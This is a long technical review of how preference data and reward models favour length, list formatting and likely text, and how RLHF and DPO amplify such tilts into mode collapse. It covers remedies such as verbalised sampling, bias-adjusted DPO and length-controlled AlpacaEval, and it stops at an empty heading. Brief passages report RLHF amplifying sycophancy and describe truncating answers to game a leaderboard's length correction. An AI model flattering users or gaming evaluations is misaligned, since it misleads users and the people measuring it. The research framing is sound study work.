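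These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The preferences are often strong but vary between scorers: responses with emojis won 87% of the time under one and 15% under another. Removing some biases can make others worse. OffsetBias targeted several biases but not formatting, and the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

People share some of these preferences. In the LMSYS Arena data, the answers users preferred contained more bold text and more lists. In PRISM, lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, about a third of the effect of length. GPT-4's preferences were typically stronger than people's, and people did not share its preference for emojis and links.

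A strong preference for a format can come from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every example with lists from a set of 71,600 comparisons and trained a reward model on the rest. The model chose lists 51% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs in which the version with a list won, 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. Adding the same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The two responses in each added pair differed only in format, and nothing in the remaining data contradicted the preference.

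List markers are easy to predict, because a "2." almost always follows a "1.", but this seems to explain little of the preference for lists. Markers make up only a small part of an answer. Adding ten markers at −0.1 nats each to a 100-token answer that averages −1.0 nats per token raises the mean by only 0.08. GPT-4 Turbo's 75.8% preference for lists corresponds to a reward gap of 1.14. If α were 0.57, as in the HelpSteer regression, a gap that size would require an increase of 2 nats per token, more than 20 times what the markers add. The comparison is rough because that α describes human raters.

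The reverse error, mistaking a preference for lists for a preference for likely text, is more plausible. Suppose the answer with a one-nat advantage in mean log-likelihood is 20 percentage points more likely to contain a list. If a rater liked lists as much as GPT-4 Turbo does, that preference would add 0.2 × 1.14, or about 0.23, to the estimate of α. This addition is 40% of the HelpSteer estimate. People seem to like lists less than GPT-4 does, so the addition for human raters is probably smaller. Still, formatting affects preferences so strongly that even a weak association with likelihood could matter.

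### When is a preference for length warranted?

Explaining how to adjust cooking times on a mountain makes an answer about boiling water longer, but also better for a cook. Treating all preference for length as bias would penalize answers like this.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed separating two parts of perceived quality:

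quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency that do not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length. (Fein and colleagues refer to it as information density, although it is an amount, not a rate per word.)

In experiments with GPT-4 as the judge, pasting the same answer three times in a row added length but no new information, and the longer version lost to the original more often than it won. Answers prompted to be detailed, without otherwise lowering quality, beat ordinary answers, which beat concise ones. The judge was therefore responding to the content that length usually brings. That makes the preference more reasonable, but not always right, because an answer can contain plenty of information that the user doesn't need.

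Hu and colleagues measure information mass as conditional entropy, which Shannon defined as the average of −log π(y|x), or minus the total log-likelihood. They cite a method of von Neumann's for their own calculation, so their numbers may differ. But under Shannon's definition, a judge that rewards information will tend to prefer responses with lower total log-likelihood. A sensible preference for fuller answers would then look like a negative α in any study that uses total log-likelihood.

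If length is valuable only for what it adds, the preference for longer answers should weaken once an answer is long enough. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and AI raters in several languages, found a similar pattern. Both kinds of rater slightly favoured longer answers, and the preference grew with the difference in length until the difference passed about 100 words, then weakened. But the researchers suspected that the longest answers contained gibberish, because the models were weak in some of the languages. The weakening may therefore reflect the models' poor output more than how much text readers want.

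In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the preference for longer outputs held across much larger length gaps. The researchers deliberately generated outputs of different quality, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. People chose it 66.9% of the time overall, and 67.1% of the time when the gap was between 337 and 595 words. To find out how much of this was due to length, the researchers had the same people judge pairs again with the lengths reversed. They acknowledge that even this doesn't isolate length bias, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting an output to hit a word count can change its quality.

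In medicine, the preference for longer answers looks unwarranted. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the clinical answers that won pairwise comparisons were systematically longer but tended to do worse on the criteria that matter for safety.

People also differ in how long they want answers to be. In PRISM, participants who had asked for shorter answers in written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern even when the comments came from earlier conversations. For some raters, λ reflects a real preference that a blanket penalty on length would override.

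### Which likelihood results control for length and format?

Among the studies of likelihood in the previous sections, only some rule out length, and fewer rule out format.

| Result | Length | Format | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer regression (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) | uses the mean, with no term for length | no term | pairs matched on correctness |
| One-word answers (Christian and colleagues) | every answer is one token | hardly applies | not measured |
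| Rewards for particular models' styles (Fein and colleagues) | likelihood per byte, with no term for length | no term | not controlled |
| Judges of short stories (Nik Khah and Bahreini) | term for log length | no term | not controlled |
| Family preference (Awuni and colleagues) | controlled | style controlled | controlled |

Dividing log-likelihood by the number of tokens or bytes reverses its usual relationship with length instead of removing it, so this does not control for length. The 2020 ratings of GPT-2's samples held length fixed, but not quality.

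Awuni and colleagues come closest to a full set of controls. They estimated that a response with a likelihood advantage of one standard deviation has a 54% chance of winning, compared with 59% in the HelpSteer regression. We would expect a lower estimate if length and format had inflated the HelpSteer figure. But they also studied AI judges rather than people and measured likelihood differently, and either difference could explain the gap.

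A more direct answer would come from fitting all three influences to pairs matched on quality:

reward gap = α × (gap in mean log-likelihood) + λ × (gap in log length) + φ × (gap in format)

The format term could count lists, headings and bold text. A base model would score each response with the prompt in front, to avoid the "Silence" problem. Researchers would match responses on clarity and completeness as well as correctness. They could fit the equation separately to human ratings, reward models' scores and AI judges' verdicts, then compare α across the three. Leaderboards already use related regressions to adjust for length.

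There are probably enough HelpSteer pairs to separate the effect of likelihood from the effects of length and format. If likelihood is correlated with length and format, the uncertainty in α grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − R²), where R is the correlation between likelihood and the combination of length and format that best predicts it. Even with an R of 0.9, which would be very high, the uncertainty would grow only from 0.07 to about 0.16, and an α of 0.57 would still be easy to distinguish from zero.

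The case for including format in the equation is less clear. A numbered list with bold headings is a conventional way to answer many questions, so part of its appeal may be the familiarity that α is supposed to capture. With a format term, α measures the effect of likely wording alone, while without one it also includes the effect of conventional layout and any effect of lists being easier to read. Publishing both estimates would show readers how much α depends on that choice.

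## What happens when a model is trained against a reward that favours likely text?

Training can turn a slight preference in the reward into a strong habit in the model. One such habit is mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers although many others would be just as good. For example, a chat model may tell the same joke almost every time someone asks for one about coffee. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters' preference for likely text is a fundamental cause of mode collapse, and support this with a short derivation.

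### How the reward sharpens the model's distribution

The derivation starts from their reward equation, without the noise term (which cancels) and with the reference model π_ref standing in for the base model:

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

The optimum of KL-penalised training is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Substituting the reward turns the α term into a power of π_ref:

exp(r/β) = exp(r_true/β) · π_ref^(α/β)

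Multiplying by the π_ref that was already there gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is zero, γ is 1. Any positive α raises γ above 1, which shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones. A smaller β strengthens this effect.

If one answer is much better than the others, its quality can outweigh the bias toward likely text. But when several answers are equally good, exp(r_true/β) is the same for all of them and cancels, so their relative probabilities depend only on π_ref^γ. This has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature to 1/γ. Suppose the reference model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With γ = 3, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. As γ grows, the most common joke's share approaches 100%.

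The derivation uses the same model as the reference and as the measure of typicality. In practice, the reference model has usually had supervised fine-tuning, while typicality is measured under the base model. If the two models are kept separate, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · π_base^(α/β) · exp(r_true/β). The base-model term then sharpens the reference model's distribution only where the two models favour the same answers.

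### Checking the units

This formula needs an α for total log-likelihood. Zhang and colleagues' estimate is for the mean, so for answers of n tokens it has to be divided by n:

γ = 1 + α / (β · n)

The table applies this to the three jokes, or to any three equally good answers of the same length. It uses α = 0.57, from the HelpSteer regression, and an illustrative β of 0.1. The calculation is not from Zhang and colleagues' paper.

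| Length of each answer | γ | Shares after training (50%, 30% and 20% before) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 token | 6.7 | 96.6%, 3.2%, 0.2% |
| 5 tokens | 2.1 | 67.8%, 22.7%, 9.5% |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 50.5%, 29.8%, 19.7% |

Putting 0.57 directly into the original formula gives γ = 6.7 at every length, but that value is correct only for one-token answers. For a 200-token story, the corrected γ is equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.97, which would hardly change the wording.

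Training could still change which kinds of story the model tells. Suppose half of the reference model's 200-token stories are conventional and half are unusual, and the conventional ones have an average log-probability 0.1 nats per token higher. Training multiplies the odds of a conventional story by exp(5.7 × 0.1), or 1.8, so the conventional share rises from 50% to 64%. If the difference were 0.62 nats, one standard deviation among HelpSteer's matched pairs, the share would rise to 97%. Typicality bias should therefore have its clearest effect on very short answers, such as names and numbers. In long answers, it could narrow the content while leaving the wording varied.

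These figures depend heavily on β. With β = 0.001, even a 200-token answer would have a γ of 3.9. The figures also assume that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly and that training reaches the optimum.

### Collapse without a biased reward

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that the KL penalty can distort preferences even when the reward represents them perfectly. This happens because the optimal policy's odds of producing one response over another are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds implied by the reward.

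One of their example prompts is a request for a drink suggestion. Suppose 60% of raters prefer tea to coffee, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, but the reference model suggests coffee nine times out of ten. With β = 1, the odds for coffee after training are 9 ÷ 1.5, or 6 to 1, so the model suggests coffee 86% of the time. With β = 0.1, training raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, about 58 to 1 for tea. Dividing by 9 leaves about 6.4 to 1, so the model suggests tea 86% of the time, which doesn't match the raters' 60% either.

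This is a bias only if the model should give each answer as often as raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues want that for questions of taste or opinion, but not for questions with one right answer.

In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the trained model virtually ignores a minority preference. This happens when the reference model gives one of two responses nearly all the probability. When they drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually gave one response close to 100% and the other close to 0%, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect the reference model's splits are so uneven because the responses differ in length.

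If so, these splits exaggerate the danger to minority opinions. Any one long, detailed case for tea may be far less probable than the sentence "I would suggest coffee", but there are so many more ways to write the long case that the model might still recommend tea half the time.

The KL penalty also cannot fully explain mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that equal rewards leave the reference model's odds unchanged at any β, so the three jokes would stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. Something else must make a model less varied than its reference model among equally good answers. Tiny differences in reward are enough if the penalty is weak. With β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

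Training can also make one answer dominate when several earn exactly the same reward. Standard reinforcement learning samples answers from the model and reinforces those that score well. If two correct answers start with probabilities of 50% and 30%, the first comes up more often, gets more reinforcement and extends its lead. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes an idealised version of this process, without a KL penalty, in which the correct answer that starts out most likely eventually takes all the probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty opposes this pressure without removing it, and needs careful tuning to prevent collapse.

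### When does training amplify a trait?

Typicality is only one trait that training can amplify. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a theorem that covers any measurable trait g of a response. In the notation used here (their β is 1/β), it says that at the optimum

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

Both the covariance and the average E are over the reference model's responses. Training increases a trait exactly when responses with more of it tend to have higher exp(r/β).

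For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the change in its frequency depends on how the average of exp(r/β) with the trait compares with the average without it. In the example of the two answers about boiling water, an α of 0.5 gave the textbook wording a reward advantage of 0.4. With β = 0.1, its exp(r/β) is 55 times as high as the other answer's. If the reference model used the textbook wording 20% of the time, the trained model would use it 93% of the time. The change is small if the reference model almost always or almost never shows the trait, because there is little variation for training to act on.

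When training is weak (large β), average rewards determine which kind of answer becomes more common. When training is stronger, a few responses with very high rewards can reverse the outcome. Suppose nine in ten formulaic answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 1, while every original answer has a reward of 0.2. Formulaic answers have the lower average reward, and with β = 1 training makes them slightly rarer. With β = 0.1, their average exp(r/β) is about 2,200, against 7.4 for the original answers, so training shifts the model heavily towards formulaic answers. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N, where the developer draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

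Optimisation can amplify a tilt in the reward but cannot create one, so Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy back to raters who prefer agreement. A tilt towards typical answers can arise without biased raters, because an accurate reward also favours likelier answers wherever they are right more often. More typical output after training is therefore not evidence of a positive α.

### How much variety is lost before preference training?

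Models' answers lose much of their variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any training on comparisons. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 through training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version learned from the reasoning of two other models, and "Instruct" learned from a broader set of examples. "RL-Zero" skipped both SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO). The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

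| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Where the loss occurred had more to do with the training data than with the method. DPO removed little from Think, which had already narrowed, and much more from Instruct. The DPO figures are also hard to attribute to human raters, because the data consisted largely of pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model, along with some pairs judged by GPT models.

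Zhang and colleagues' own measurements show a similar early loss. They had the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models continue poems and scored the variety of the results. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompting, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the total fall came before preference training. DPO still nearly halved the remaining score, so preferences may also have a substantial effect.

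Some of the lost diversity doesn't matter to users, because it came from the base model's many different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this part by comparing only correct answers. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, 38% of the fall in diversity remained, and on a test of following instructions, 83% remained. In open-ended tasks, the trained models' vocabulary stayed varied or became more varied, while the content narrowed. A typicality bias could produce that pattern in long answers, but so could imitating examples with little variety in content.

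Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that training on more SFT examples made models' output less diverse. The models that fitted the examples most closely had the least varied output. But SFT does not always narrow a model. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), four models were trained on real people's survey answers. Three of them had started out repeating themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. A model trained by imitation reproduces the variety of its examples, so one trained on the output of two other models will end up narrow.

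### How DPO differs

DPO inherits typicality bias from the comparisons it is trained on, even though its implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref), subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood. If raters choose likelier answers more often, DPO can fit their choices only by raising the probability of those answers relative to the reference model. At the optimum, the implicit reward equals r_true plus the typicality term, apart from a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore has the same ideal solution as training against a separate reward model with the same γ.

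If the raters have no such bias, the reference model still influences the result. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out when DPO reverses a ranking that the reference model has wrong. Let s be the share of raters who prefer the better answer, and c the number of nats by which the reference model favours the worse one. The ideal solution gives the better answer a higher probability only if

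s / (1 − s) > exp(β · c)

DPO normally uses total log-likelihoods, as Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, so c can be large. If two 100-token answers differ by 0.2 nats per token, c is 20. With β = 0.1, more than 88% of raters must then prefer the better answer before the ranking changes. At 0.5 nats per token, more than 99.3% must prefer it.

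Real training usually stops well short of the ideal solution. The loss on a pair starts at 0.69, and for c = 20 it must fall below 0.13 before the ranking changes. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because DPO widened the gap on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

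They also tested two public DPO models, Zephyr-7B and Tulu-2-7B, on a set of human comparisons. In both models, the preferred answer had the higher total log-likelihood only 42% of the time. It had the higher mean log-likelihood 54% of the time in Zephyr and 53% in Tulu, barely better than guessing. The totals give lower figures partly because preferred answers tend to be longer. Two models trained with reinforcement learning, Gemma 7B IT and Llama 2 7B Chat, did no better, so the weakness is not limited to DPO.

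A model that ranks answers poorly can still be a good assistant, because users see what it generates, which may be neither of the two answers in a comparison. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate (the share of head-to-head contests the model won) rose together early in training. As the model moved further from its reference model, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. Shi and colleagues found that raising the likelihood of preferred answers did not reliably improve performance, and that slightly lower likelihoods tended to go with more diverse output.

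### Verbalised sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training. Their prompt, which they call verbalised sampling, asks the model for five responses and a probability for each. It can also ask for responses with probabilities below some threshold, such as 10%. In poems, stories and jokes, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time, with the same total number of responses. People also noticed a difference when they rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

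| Task | One response at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the improvement. The jokes already written are in the model's context, which makes repetition easy to avoid. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities made more of a difference.

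Verbalised sampling takes more time and computation if the user wants only one answer, and weaker models sometimes write worse responses with it. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The method also restores only part of the base model's diversity. On the poem task, Tulu 3 after DPO scored about 30% with verbalised sampling, compared with 10.8% with ordinary prompting and 45.4% for the base model. Springer and colleagues likewise found that asking for several stories at once narrowed the gap to the base model but did not close it.

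The prompt's success shows that the model can still produce a wide range of answers, but it doesn't explain why the model stopped giving them. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical argument for the method assumes a model that has already collapsed onto the most likely response to each prompt. Such a model gives the most common joke when asked for one joke, and a typical distribution of jokes when asked for a distribution. The method works the same way whether biased raters, narrow examples or reinforcement learning caused the collapse.

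In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that should have chosen evenly among several options picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the favoured option was ahead by more than 14 nats. The paper attributes this to instruction tuning, but typicality bias could also produce a gap that large. For one-token answers, a γ of 6.7 would turn a gap of 2.1 nats in the reference model into one of 14.

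With Tulu 3, verbalised sampling scored about 30% after SFT as well, before the model had trained on any comparisons, while ordinary prompting scored 20.8%. At least part of the problem that verbalised sampling corrects must therefore have a cause other than biased comparisons.

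## Can a constant term separate familiarity from quality?

To undo the part of mode collapse caused by biased comparisons, a developer has to decide how much of the raters' preference for likely answers to remove and how much to keep as quality. Transport economists face a similar problem. They can measure how long a bus journey takes and what it costs, but people also avoid buses for reasons surveys don't record. To account for these reasons, economists add an alternative-specific constant to their choice model, a term that captures the average appeal of an option beyond its measured attributes.

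### Constants in a choice between bus and car

The economist Daniel McFadden developed the logit model for choices like this in the early 1970s, and Train, in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, gives a textbook treatment. For a choice between car and bus, the model might be

log-odds of driving = k − 0.05 × (extra minutes by car) − 0.3 × (extra cost by car)

Here k is the constant for the car. If the car and the bus take the same time and cost the same, and 70% of people drive, then k is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Each minute is worth 0.05, so the bus would have to be 17 minutes faster to attract half the travellers.

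The 0.85 includes the effect of everything the model leaves out. Shopping is easier to carry by car, buses run late, and some people drive out of habit or think buses are beneath them. A planner who treated the whole 0.85 as prejudice would ignore real inconvenience. The planner couldn't find this mistake by checking the model's fit, because a logit model with a full set of constants reproduces each option's share of the choices exactly, whatever the reasons behind them.

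Only differences between constants affect the predictions. *Discrete choice models*, a textbook chapter, uses data on journeys between Toronto and Montreal in 1989 by train, air, bus and car. Adding 5 to all four constants leaves every predicted probability the same. Researchers therefore set one constant to zero and estimate the other three. In general, with J options they can estimate J − 1 constants. Zeng and colleagues note that comparisons likewise determine a unique reward function only once someone fixes the reward of a reference option.

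### Constants for AI responses

Thousands of travellers choose between the same car and the same bus, but most AI responses appear in only one comparison. Giving each response its own constant would be useless, because the best fit would give the winner an infinitely high score and predict nothing about any other response. Each constant therefore has to cover a class of responses, such as those from one model, with a list, or in one band of likelihood.

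Constants for source models are already standard. A model's score on a Bradley–Terry leaderboard is an alternative-specific constant, since it measures how strongly people prefer that model's answers on average. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes extensions that also give scores to tools, frameworks and human players. Leaderboards treat these constants as quality, but someone studying bias would use the same arithmetic and call the constant for familiar answers a bias, and the regression can't be used to determine which interpretation is right.

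As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a choice model with constants for likelihood bands, so this step is only a proposal. Four bands would give three constants, which could show whether raters' preference rises and then falls with likelihood, as it did for GPT-2's text. Entering log-likelihood as a covariate with a single coefficient, as the HelpSteer regression does, takes less data but assumes a linear effect.

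Other researchers have used McFadden's model for reward models, though for a different purpose. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets raters reject every response to a prompt. It sets the reward of rejecting them all to zero for each prompt, so a positive reward means that a response is better than nothing. This doesn't separate familiarity from quality, because raters who like familiar text will also accept it more often.

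For AI judges, the connection to McFadden's model is exact. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a language model must answer with a single token, its choice follows the conditional logit formula, so the raw scores behind its probabilities work as utilities. A researcher can read a judge's log-odds from one comparison instead of collecting many votes.

This makes some biases easy to isolate. Suppose a judge gives "A" a 70% chance, and after the two answers swap places it gives "A" 55%. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0.20. Half their sum, 0.52, is the constant for being shown first, and half their difference, 0.32, is the judge's preference between the answers. The method works because the same answer can appear in either position. Familiarity is harder to isolate because nobody can make a text less familiar without changing it.

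Constants estimated from pairs may also fail when people choose among more than two responses. The logit model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of the others. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that human preferences for text violate this assumption. Suppose raters split evenly between the textbook answer about boiling water and the one about air leaning on the pot. If you add a close paraphrase of the textbook answer, the logit model predicts that each response will get a third of the choices, so the two textbook versions together will get two thirds. But raters who see those versions as interchangeable would probably still split about evenly between the textbook explanation and the one about air.

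### One set of votes, several explanations

Suppose raters compare familiar and unfamiliar answers with the same quality score, and the familiar answer wins 60% of the time. The constant for familiarity is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If one point on the quality scale is worth 0.8 in log-odds, familiarity is worth 0.41/0.8, or about half a point.

If the quality scores miss something that familiar answers tend to have, such as clarity, the same votes fit other explanations:

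| | Familiar answers are no better | Half a point better | One point better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds from unmeasured quality | 0 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Log-odds from raters' bias | 0.41 | 0 | −0.39 |
| Familiar answer wins, measured quality equal | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Familiar answer wins, measured quality one point lower | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Familiar answer wins, measured quality one point higher | 77% | 77% | 77% |

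In the last column, raters are biased *against* familiar text, but familiar answers still win most of the time because they are much better. All three explanations predict the same result for every comparison.

More votes would not separate quality from bias. The 95% interval for the constant narrows from about 0.28 to 0.53 with 1,000 pairs to between 0.39 and 0.42 with 100,000, but the constant still measures only their total effect. Economists call this a failure of identification, meaning that the data could not determine the quantity however many observations there were.

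Whether the developer should subtract the 0.41 from the reward depends on which explanation is correct. If the raters are biased and the developer leaves it in, training with a KL coefficient of 0.1 multiplies the odds of familiar answers by about 58. If familiar answers really are half a point better and the developer subtracts it, the reward no longer favors the better answers.

### Bias-adjusted DPO

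Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, turned this problem into a training method and proved what votes can and cannot determine. Their method, bias-adjusted DPO, requires the developer to name an attribute that should not count as quality, such as length. Annotator k then perceives a reward of

r(x,y) + θₖ · δ(x,y)

where δ is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and θₖ is that annotator's bias towards it. For each comparison, the loss is

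−log σ(u + θₖ · [δ(winner) − δ(loser)])

where σ is the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula and u is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. Training adjusts the language model and the biases together. Afterwards the developer discards the biases. If every θₖ is zero, this is ordinary DPO.

In the 60% example, u is zero at the start of training, and DPO gives every comparison a weight of 0.5. The familiar answers' wins push the model towards familiar text by 0.6 × 0.5, and their losses push it away by 0.4 × 0.5, which leaves a net push of 0.1 towards familiar text. With θ at 0.41, a familiar answer's win has a weight of 0.4, because bias partly explains it, and a loss has a weight of 0.6. The pushes of 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.6 then cancel.

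The theorem concerns what the votes say about θ. Take pairs of responses that differ only in the attribute, and let *a* be what the attribute is really worth. The log-odds that annotator k prefers the response with the attribute are

a + θₖ

Suppose Ana picks the familiar wording in 60% of such pairs and Ben picks it in 50%. Then a + θ is 0.41 for Ana and zero for Ben. Ana may be biased towards familiar wording while Ben is neutral, or familiar wording may add 0.41 to a response's quality, in which case Ana is neutral and Ben is biased against it. Either way, Ana's bias is 0.41 higher than Ben's.

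Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If you add c to the reward of every response with the attribute and subtract c from every annotator's bias, no predicted vote changes. The votes therefore determine how annotators' biases differ, but not the level they share. Even the difference between two annotators can be determined only if they judged some of the same pairs in which only one response had the attribute, or if a chain of other annotators with such overlaps links them. If the annotators fall into groups with no such link between them, each group has its own unknown level.

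The shared level matters most for the trained model. A language model has no information about which annotator will judge its answer, so it cannot reproduce the differences between annotators, though it can easily reproduce a preference they share. Methods that look for disagreement between annotators miss this shared preference. On the same data, Group-DRO, which gives more weight to groups that the model fits badly, removed at most 18% of the bias.

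#### What the experiments found

To test the method on a known bias, Ferrara and colleagues signed responses from UltraFeedback with first names typical of women or men, and of Black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators then voted, with an average bias of about 1.0 in log-odds towards women's names and the same towards Black names. The researchers also used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 real annotators, and counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one. The table shows results for the version with a single bias shared by all annotators.

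| Attribute | Model | Before | After DPO | After bias-adjusted DPO | Share of DPO's shift removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a woman's name | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 89% |
| Probability of a woman's name | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 95% |
| Probability of a Black name | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 81% |
| Probability of a Black name | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 93% |
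| Tokens per answer | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 289 | 385 | 341 | 45% |
| Tokens per answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 310 | 378 | 344 | 50% |

The method removed 81% to 95% of the planted shift and about half of DPO's lengthening. Nobody knows how long the answers should be, so removing half may or may not be enough. Ferrara and colleagues therefore checked how much better the trained model predicted annotators' votes on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs. A model that had learned to prefer length would do better on the pairs that differed in length. For the smaller model, this advantage was 0.126 after DPO and 0.019 after bias-adjusted DPO. The remaining extra length could therefore come from content that raters liked for other reasons.

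These results are consistent with the theorem. The votes cannot identify a shared bias, but the developer specified what to remove by declaring the attribute and starting from a reference model that used it at a certain rate. Training begins with every bias at zero and the language model equal to the reference model. The shared bias term learns faster than the language model, so it absorbs the annotators' preference first, and the model stays near its original rate. When the researchers gave each annotator a separate bias with no shared term, the average bias grew more slowly. For length, it stopped at 61% of the level that the shared term reached. The loss allows all of these outcomes, so the speed of learning partly determines how much of the preference is treated as bias.

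A developer can also choose the level directly. Ferrara and colleagues took the small DPO model, which signed with a woman's name 96% of the time, and trained it further on its own answers, using a fixed offset and no annotators. This calibration lowered the rate to 50%, and other offsets brought it to 26% or 68%. Half is a natural target for names, but there is no such target for length, formatting or typicality.

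The method also works with attributes that vary continuously, so a developer could declare a response's mean log-likelihood under a base model, though nobody appears to have tried this. Each annotator's bias would then be their typicality weight, α. By the same algebra, adding c times the log-likelihood to the reward and subtracting c from every α would leave all predicted votes unchanged. If the bias terms absorbed the shared preference, training would no longer sharpen the reference model's distribution, but the model would keep any leaning it already had towards likely text. Bias from any undeclared attribute would also remain, as in the signature experiment, where declaring only one of the two name biases left the other in the model.

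### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Leaderboards use the same kind of regression to adjust scores after the votes are in. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted

log-odds that model m beats baseline b = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(length gap / its standard deviation) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ

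Here θₘ is a constant for the model, φ is the effect of length, and the last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function flattens for large gaps, so a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted win rates over the instructions.

Before the correction for length, a developer could change a model's score a lot just by asking for longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when the model was prompted to be concise and 64.3% when it was prompted to give as much detail as possible. With length control, the win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also moved an older version of GPT-4 with short answers up 20 places on the leaderboard and the open model Guanaco-13B down 12.

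The corrected ranking also agreed better with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although a gain that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The improvement suggests that GPT-4 favored longer responses more than people did. It can't show how much length should count, because human voters may have a length bias too. As in Ferrara and colleagues' theorem, comparing two kinds of judge reveals the difference between their biases but not the level they share.

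An attack on the leaderboard shows what happens when length and quality can't be separated. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were good and about as long as the baseline's, so the short answers were also the bad ones. The true win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted 25.9% at equal length. The researchers then added a penalty that keeps φ small, so that the model's own constant explains a loss wherever possible. This lowered the predicted win rate to 12.2% and hardly affected models that weren't gaming the leaderboard. The penalty is sensible, but it reflects the designers' judgment about cheating rather than evidence from the votes.

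Karan and Du were still reporting results on AlpacaEval in 2025. Dubois and colleagues note that other biases could enter the regression in the same way as length. These would include a preference for likely text.

### Style control on Arena

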